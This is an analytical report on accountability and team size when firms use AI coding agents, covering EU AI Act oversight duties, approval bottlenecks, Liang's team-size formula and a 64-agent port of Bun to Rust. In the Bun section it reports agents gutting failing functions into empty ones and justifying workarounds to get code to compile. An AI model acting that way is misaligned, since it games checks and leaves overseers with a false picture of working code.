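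The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, and Article 26(2) requires the organisation using it to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty applies yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The National Law Review reports that it postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products follow in 2028.

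Even then, coding agents will mostly fall outside these duties, because nothing in the Act classifies them as high-risk, as Farrag and Saber point out. A hiring system is covered, but an agent that writes part of one is not covered for that reason alone. A tool that assigns work based on people's behaviour or traits, or evaluates their performance, may count as high-risk, and some team-management agents could do that.

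### One named approver

The kernel's rule, GitHub's restriction and the reported Amazon policy all make a particular person put their name to a change. The advantages are that customers and managers know whom to ask, nobody can assume that someone else is checking, and the approver can't dilute the blame among colleagues in the way Holmström's theorem describes.

The person who signs off on work may not have time to read it. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) distinguish authority, the formal right to approve a decision, from capacity, the ability to understand it in the time available. They use "responsibility vacuum" for cases where nobody has both, and "ritual review" for approval that no longer reflects understanding.

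Suppose an approver has three hours a day for reviews and needs 18 minutes to understand a change, which allows ten a day. If agents submit 30 a day, the approver can spend six minutes on each, or read ten properly and approve the other 20 unread. If they leave the other 20 instead, 200 changes will be waiting after two working weeks. Management can see that backlog, but the record of approvals looks the same whether or not the approver read a change. An approver under pressure to keep work moving will probably rush the reviews or approve changes unread.

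An approver who could not have read everything is a moral crumple zone. They appear in the record as the person who let the fault through, although they may have had no say in how many agents the team ran.

Romanchuk and Bondar go further, arguing that adding automatic tests makes matters worse because busy reviewers look at the test results instead of the code. They offer no data, and the claim is too strong because tests also remove faults. An approver who relies on a good test for the tax calculation may be making the best use of 18 minutes. Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that understanding collapses abruptly beyond some volume, but a gradual decline would fit their reasoning equally well.

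Approval was a weak guarantee long before agents. Farrag and Saber cite a study at Microsoft in which only 14 percent of review comments concerned defects. But they also cite research on three open-source projects in which components whose changes received little review discussion had more defects after release. Approval without much reading has therefore probably always let more defects through, and agents increase the number of changes approved this way.

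Romanchuk and Bondar propose making people answer for batches of changes or whole systems instead of individual changes. One person might own the invoicing system and answer for its failures, whoever or whatever caused them. The owner would decide which changes to read, which to sample and which to leave to tests. This resembles Holmström's remedy because it judges results rather than effort. It also has the weakness Rasmusen identified, because the owner bears the risk of faults that reasonable care would not have caught. A firm can reduce this risk by bearing the financial consequences itself and asking the owner only to explain the failure.

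Letting an agent approve low-risk changes, as Cursor allows, also reduces the number of approvals people have to give. The person who sets the risk level then answers for the changes the agent approves. They can make that decision carefully and review it each month, unlike the thirtieth approval of the day, but this works only if the firm records who set the level and why.

The kernel's approach makes whoever submits a change responsible for it before a reviewer sees it. Someone who runs six agents must read the output of all six and cannot pass that job to a maintainer. This limits how much people submit, provided that maintainers reject careless submissions.

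All these arrangements depend on whether the accountable person can refuse work. In the example above, an approver who could limit submissions to ten a day would leave some agents idle, which is a small loss. Without that power, the approver must either let the queue grow or approve work without properly checking it, and the firm has less right to blame them for the fault.

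## Team size and the division of work

One accountable person can read only so many changes a day, so a firm that wants more finished work from its agents eventually has to add people. Those people have to spend time keeping up with one another. The right number of people for a project therefore depends on how much work agents leave for them and how much time each extra person takes from the others once everyone has agents.

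### The work that stays with people

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) treats a project as a long list of decisions. Some are routine, meaning the agent can infer what the person wants. The others are novel, and a person has to make them. Human effort consists of specifying the novel decisions, verifying the agent's output, correcting its errors, and breaking the project into pieces agents can handle.

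The table applies Liang's settings to a project of 1,000 decisions, 300 of them novel. Each decision would take a person an hour without AI. Specifying a novel decision takes an hour, and correcting an error takes two hours. The weaker agent gets 95 percent of routine decisions and 30 percent of novel ones right. The stronger agent gets 99 percent of routine decisions and 70 percent of novel ones right, and catches four fifths of its own errors.

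| Human hours | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 300 | 300 |
| Verifying | 50 | 20 |
| Correcting | 490 | 39 |
| Total | 840 | 359 |

The stronger agent saves nearly all the correction time but none of the specification time. Liang's simulations, which leave out the time spent breaking down the work, give almost the same totals. The weaker agent probably looks worse than it should, because the calculation assumes it still gets 70 percent of novel decisions wrong after a person has spent an hour specifying each one.

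A project twice as big needs twice the human hours in both columns. Liang argues that the human effort an agent needs either grows in proportion to project size or does not grow at all. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, as Liang acknowledges, so the assumptions matter more than the simulations.

The weakest assumption is probably that the share of novel decisions stays fixed throughout a project. An agent that learned from each answer would face fewer novel decisions over time, and human effort would grow much more slowly than the project. Liang considers this the most likely way for the theory to fail. Stored notes already provide a little of this learning, as when the agents stopped picking the wrong login module once they had a note. Liang also assumes that decisions are independent, but one instruction can settle thousands of them. The theory further assumes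 that someone has to inspect the output, but tests or proofs can sometimes do that.

The paper makes a related claim that agents speed up routine work but not work at the frontier. Six months later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Liang had allowed for an exception in fields where a program can check the result, so the proof is stronger evidence against the general claim than against the paper's model.

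Liang is also too pessimistic in saying that checks become less frequent only slowly as agents improve. Cutting the error rate to a tenth cuts the number of checks to about a tenth. Suppose a person checks often enough that each stretch of unchecked work has at least an 80 percent chance of being right. If each step is 95 percent reliable, the person has to check every 4 steps. At 99 percent reliability, the person has to check every 22 steps, and at 99.9 percent, every 223.

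### Why stronger agents could favour smaller teams

Liang writes the time a team needs to finish a project as

T(n) = cE/n + (β + γτ)n.

The symbols mean the following:

- n is the number of people, each of whom has agents.
- E is the number of decisions in the project.
- c is the human time that each decision still needs.
- β is the time each person spends, per team member, keeping a common understanding of what they are building.
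- τ is each person's output with agents, as a multiple of their output without them.
- γ is the time each person spends, per team member, fitting that member's work into the product, for every unit of τ.

Adding a person leaves everyone a smaller share of the work but costs each member another β + γτ. Because τ is in that cost, a newcomer costs the others more when everyone's agents are stronger. Liang calls this the "AI-era Brooks's law". The team finishes soonest when it has

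n = √(cE/(β + γτ))

people.

Suppose a project has 5,000 decisions, and agents multiply each person's output by ten and cut the human time per decision to a tenth of an hour. That leaves 500 hours of human work. With β at half an hour and γ at a tenth of an hour, each added person adds 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.5 hours of coordination for every member. The 18th person reduces each member's share of the work from 29.4 hours to 27.8, which slightly outweighs the added coordination. The 19th would save each member less than 1.5 hours, so the project would take longer.

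| Output per person (τ) | Cost of each added person, in hours | Best team | Time to finish, in hours | Best team if the project grows with τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 60 | 84 | 85 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 32 | 63 | 71 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 18 | 55 | 58 |

The last column applies Liang's formula to a case the paper doesn't work out, in which a firm uses its agents to attempt a proportionally bigger project. The best team size then falls only from 100 to 58. So most of the fall from 100 to 18 happens because agents leave people less to do. Even if integration took no time, the best size for the original project would still fall to 32.

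Liang writes that five engineers with the strongest agents can match 50 without any. The arithmetic holds, since the five finish in 108 hours and the 50 in 125 with these numbers. But Liang chose the numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured β or γ. The "best" team, with 18 people, is only the fastest, and its members spend half their time coordinating. A team of nine would take about 69 hours instead of 55, but would use less than two thirds as many person-hours.

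The formula assumes that each colleague takes up a fixed number of hours, however long the project lasts. In the channel model, each colleague instead takes up a fixed share of the week, so the best team size does not depend on the amount of work. In Liang's figures, the overhead of each added person triples between the first row and the last. If the share of the week also tripled, from 2 to 6 percent, the best team size would fall from about 25 people to 9. Both models favour smaller teams, but in the channel model the whole effect comes from integration, which is the part with the least evidence.

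The Jellyfish firms provide some evidence that integration takes longer as output grows, since their approval times rose by more than half after they adopted agents. However, most of the integration work fell on the few people who already knew the code, and Liang's formula spreads it over everyone. A team whose changes are waiting for its only qualified reviewer might gain a lot from a second one. The formula cannot show this gain because it treats integration only as overhead that comes with having people, not as work they can share.

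### Standard interfaces and reusable tests

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect coordination to grow much more slowly than Liang does. They study a firm that assembles its work from many specialised agents, often from outside suppliers. Connecting every pair of 20 agents takes 190 connections, and a 21st agent adds 20 more, whereas connecting each agent to one shared standard takes 20 connections, and a 21st agent adds one.

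The firm still has to check the results. Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking a task that involves k agents as

b·kᵍ + d·q·k².

The first part is the cost of checking each agent's work separately. If the firm can reuse tests from task to task, g is less than 1, and doubling the number of agents less than doubles this cost. The second part is the cost of checking that the agents' results agree with one another, and q is the share of agents whose work depends on another's. For example, the results of an agent that calculates tax and one that rounds the total need to be compared, but those of agents that look up different suppliers' addresses do not. The parameters b and d scale the two costs.

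Suppose b and d are both 1 and g is 0.5. If no agent depends on another, going from 4 agents to 16 doubles the work of checking, from 2 to 4. If 5 percent of agents depend on another, the work rises sixfold, from 2.8 to 16.8.

Klein and Wieczorek say their argument fails if q grows in proportion to the number of agents available, because checking then becomes quadratic. But q is a share, so it cannot grow past 1. The simpler danger is that tasks come to involve more agents, because the second part of their formula then dominates even if q is small and constant. A firm that keeps each task to three or four agents can add as many suppliers as it likes without much trouble.

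They expect the approach to work for tasks that mostly involve reading information or making reversible changes. They expect it to fail for accounting ledgers and safety-critical control systems, where many parts must agree exactly. Software falls somewhere in between. Cataldo and Herbsleb linked software failures to missed conversations, which suggests that its parts depend on one another more than their owners think.

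The theory makes two testable predictions. Connecting a new agent should take about the same effort however many agents a firm already has, and coordination overhead per task should stay roughly constant as more agents join. Klein and Wieczorek have not tested either prediction. They mention that connecting a tool through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI to other software, often takes about the same small effort each time, but they call this kind of evidence an early signal. They also founded a company that builds infrastructure for such firms.

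Reusable tests would lower Liang's γ, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. If γ fell to a tenth of its value, the best team size in the last row of Liang's table would be 29 instead of 18, still far below 100. Klein and Wieczorek also predict smaller firms, but their argument is that a firm that can easily buy specialised work from outside agents has less reason to employ specialists.

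### Has AI repealed Brooks's law?

In the Fortune article *The 50-year-old law that governed every software company just broke*, Casado and Nagaraj (2026) argue that companies building AI models can quickly turn money into better products without a large engineering team, because the models improve with more computing power and data. Martin Casado is a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Abhishek Nagaraj is a professor at Berkeley's business school. According to Andreessen Horowitz's internal data, larger AI companies earn nearly three times as much revenue per employee as other software and technology companies.

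This argument is about buying computers instead of hiring programmers. Brooks warned about adding people, so a company that buys chips instead avoids the problem without disproving his law. Revenue per employee also depends on demand and prices, and it does not subtract computing costs. Model companies have not stopped hiring. Anthropic, one of the examples in the article, tripled in size in a year, and its staff spent more time in meetings.

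Wes McKinney, the programmer who created the data-analysis library pandas, writes code almost entirely through agents, using more than 10 billion tokens a month. In his essay *The Mythical Agent-Month*, he argues that having fewer people on a project reduces the number of communication channels between them, but creates a different coordination problem, in which separate agent sessions produce contradictory plans that a person has to reconcile.

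McKinney uses a distinction from Brooks's later essay *No Silver Bullet*. Essential complexity belongs to the problem itself, such as the tax rules an invoice must follow. Accidental complexity comes from the tools and methods used to solve it. Agents remove accidental complexity very well, but they also add it by writing unnecessary defensive code. On two of McKinney's projects, agents started to get lost in their own code at around 100,000 lines. McKinney's colleagues at the software company Posit saw agents struggle much more in codebases of over a million lines.

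McKinney concludes that the main limits on a project are now design, taste, and choosing what to build. That would favour a small team with one clear vision, as Brooks also recommended. The evidence is one expert's experience, and McKinney concedes that the problems might look quaint in two years. There is already a partial counterexample to the size limit.

### One engineer and 64 agents

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating a codebase more than five times that size. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. It was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and its developers kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler catches many of the mistakes that cause these problems. In May 2026 Sumner, who created Bun, moved it to Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once.

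Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, which Claude wrote up as a guide. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. The agents finished a draft within about two days, but "absolutely none of it worked yet," Sumner writes. The remaining time went into getting it to compile and pass Bun's tests.

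About two minutes into the main run, agents sharing a copy of the code began undoing one another's work with Git commands. Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies. Later, when told to make the code compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment, and both problems stopped within a few hours.

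Sumner alone could direct 64 agents by supervising a few repeating procedures instead of individual agents. The developers interviewed at Microsoft mostly ran two to four. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors, the procedure divided them among the agents, and the compiler could later confirm whether each one was gone. The agents rarely needed an answer that only Sumner could give.

The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, and that the team would never have spent that long on it. Nobody can check this estimate. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. The 11 days leave out the work after the merge, which included 11 rounds of security review and repairs to 19 known faults that the tests had missed.

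### Why translation divides so well

Agents translating an existing program can find in the old code most of the answers they would otherwise need from a person. In Liang's terms, almost no decisions are novel, because the new version should do whatever the old one did. An agent translating one file also has little to ask the agent working on the next, since the old code already defines the interface between the files. Separate teams building a new product have to agree on their interfaces as they go.

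Existing tests then check the combined result, whoever wrote each part. Bun's suite makes over a million checks, and its developers wrote it in TypeScript, so the same tests ran against both versions. People had written those tests against a working program, so they are much stronger evidence than tests an agent writes for its own code. The tests still missed the 19 faults, which were mostly in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

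The hardest part of the port was the new design it required, because Sumner wanted to split the program into about 100 separately compiled units that the old version did not have. These units kept ending up with circular dependencies. Before the agents could fix errors in parallel, Sumner had to have them work out where each piece of code belonged and write that down for the whole project.

OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes an attempt to build a new product without any handwritten code. ericfode's *Harness Engineering* (2026), a summary of the article, gives the figures. Three engineers started with an empty repository in August 2025, and five months later the team had seven engineers and about a million lines of code. Each engineer averaged about 3.5 pull requests a day. OpenAI estimates that the product took a tenth of the usual time.

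OpenAI also reports that output rose as the team grew from three people to seven. This does not necessarily contradict Brooks, because the growth added only 18 communication channels, and seven is far below the best team size in any row of Liang's table. The agents and the team's skill in using them probably also improved over those months. The case is better evidence that a small team can produce a very large program than that the program needed so much code.

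### Companies that reorganised roles

Outside software projects, the best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising people's roles. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), two thirds of the companies had cut back hiring because of AI, and only two had eliminated jobs outright. One start-up said it would need four times as many staff without AI.

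Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, describes two kinds of reorganisation. Some companies gave one person a whole workflow. Others moved staff to the work that had become the bottleneck, such as code review, sales judgement and strategic decisions. Wilmers and colleagues report a similar change among Anthropic's hiring managers, who now give more weight to autonomy and judgement and less to technical expertise.

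Giving one person the whole workflow reduces β. Suppose four specialists each handle one step of every customer contract, so each contract passes between people three times. If each specialist instead handles a quarter of the customers from start to finish, with agents doing the steps that person knows less well, no contract passes between people. The team is the same size but has much less to discuss. However, a second person no longer sees each contract, so a wrong price is more likely to reach the customer, and nobody can easily take over when the owner is away.

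Some companies kept a second person on purpose. Huxiu describes law firms in which AI drafts documents and a junior and a senior lawyer review them together, so that the junior lawyer still learns to judge drafts. This takes more of the senior lawyer's time than reviewing alone, but the firm will need experienced lawyers later.

The interviews also contain an example of γτ from ordinary office work. Employees at one company used the term "Claude grenades" for long AI-generated documents that heavy users passed to colleagues. One user sent the IT team seven pages of instructions that took very little time to produce, but each recipient had to work out what they meant. If everyone on a team does this, the amount of reading grows with both the number of people and the output of their agents, as in Liang's formula.

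Anthropic interviewed its own customers and chose them for variety, so the proportions do not apply to companies in general. The proportions also describe whole companies rather than project teams. A firm that hires fewer people may keep its project teams the same size and run fewer projects, or shrink the teams and run more.

None of these sources measures whether project teams have become smaller since 2025. Casado and Nagaraj compare revenue per employee, while Sumner and OpenAI each wrote about one team because its results were unusual. Jellyfish's records could probably answer the question, since they link staff to the code and issues they work on. Researchers could count the people on each project before and after a firm adopted agents, and compare the change with that at firms that had not yet adopted them. They would also have to measure each project's planned scope, because with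 the strongest agents Liang's formula gives a best team size of 18 for the original project and 58 for one ten times as large.
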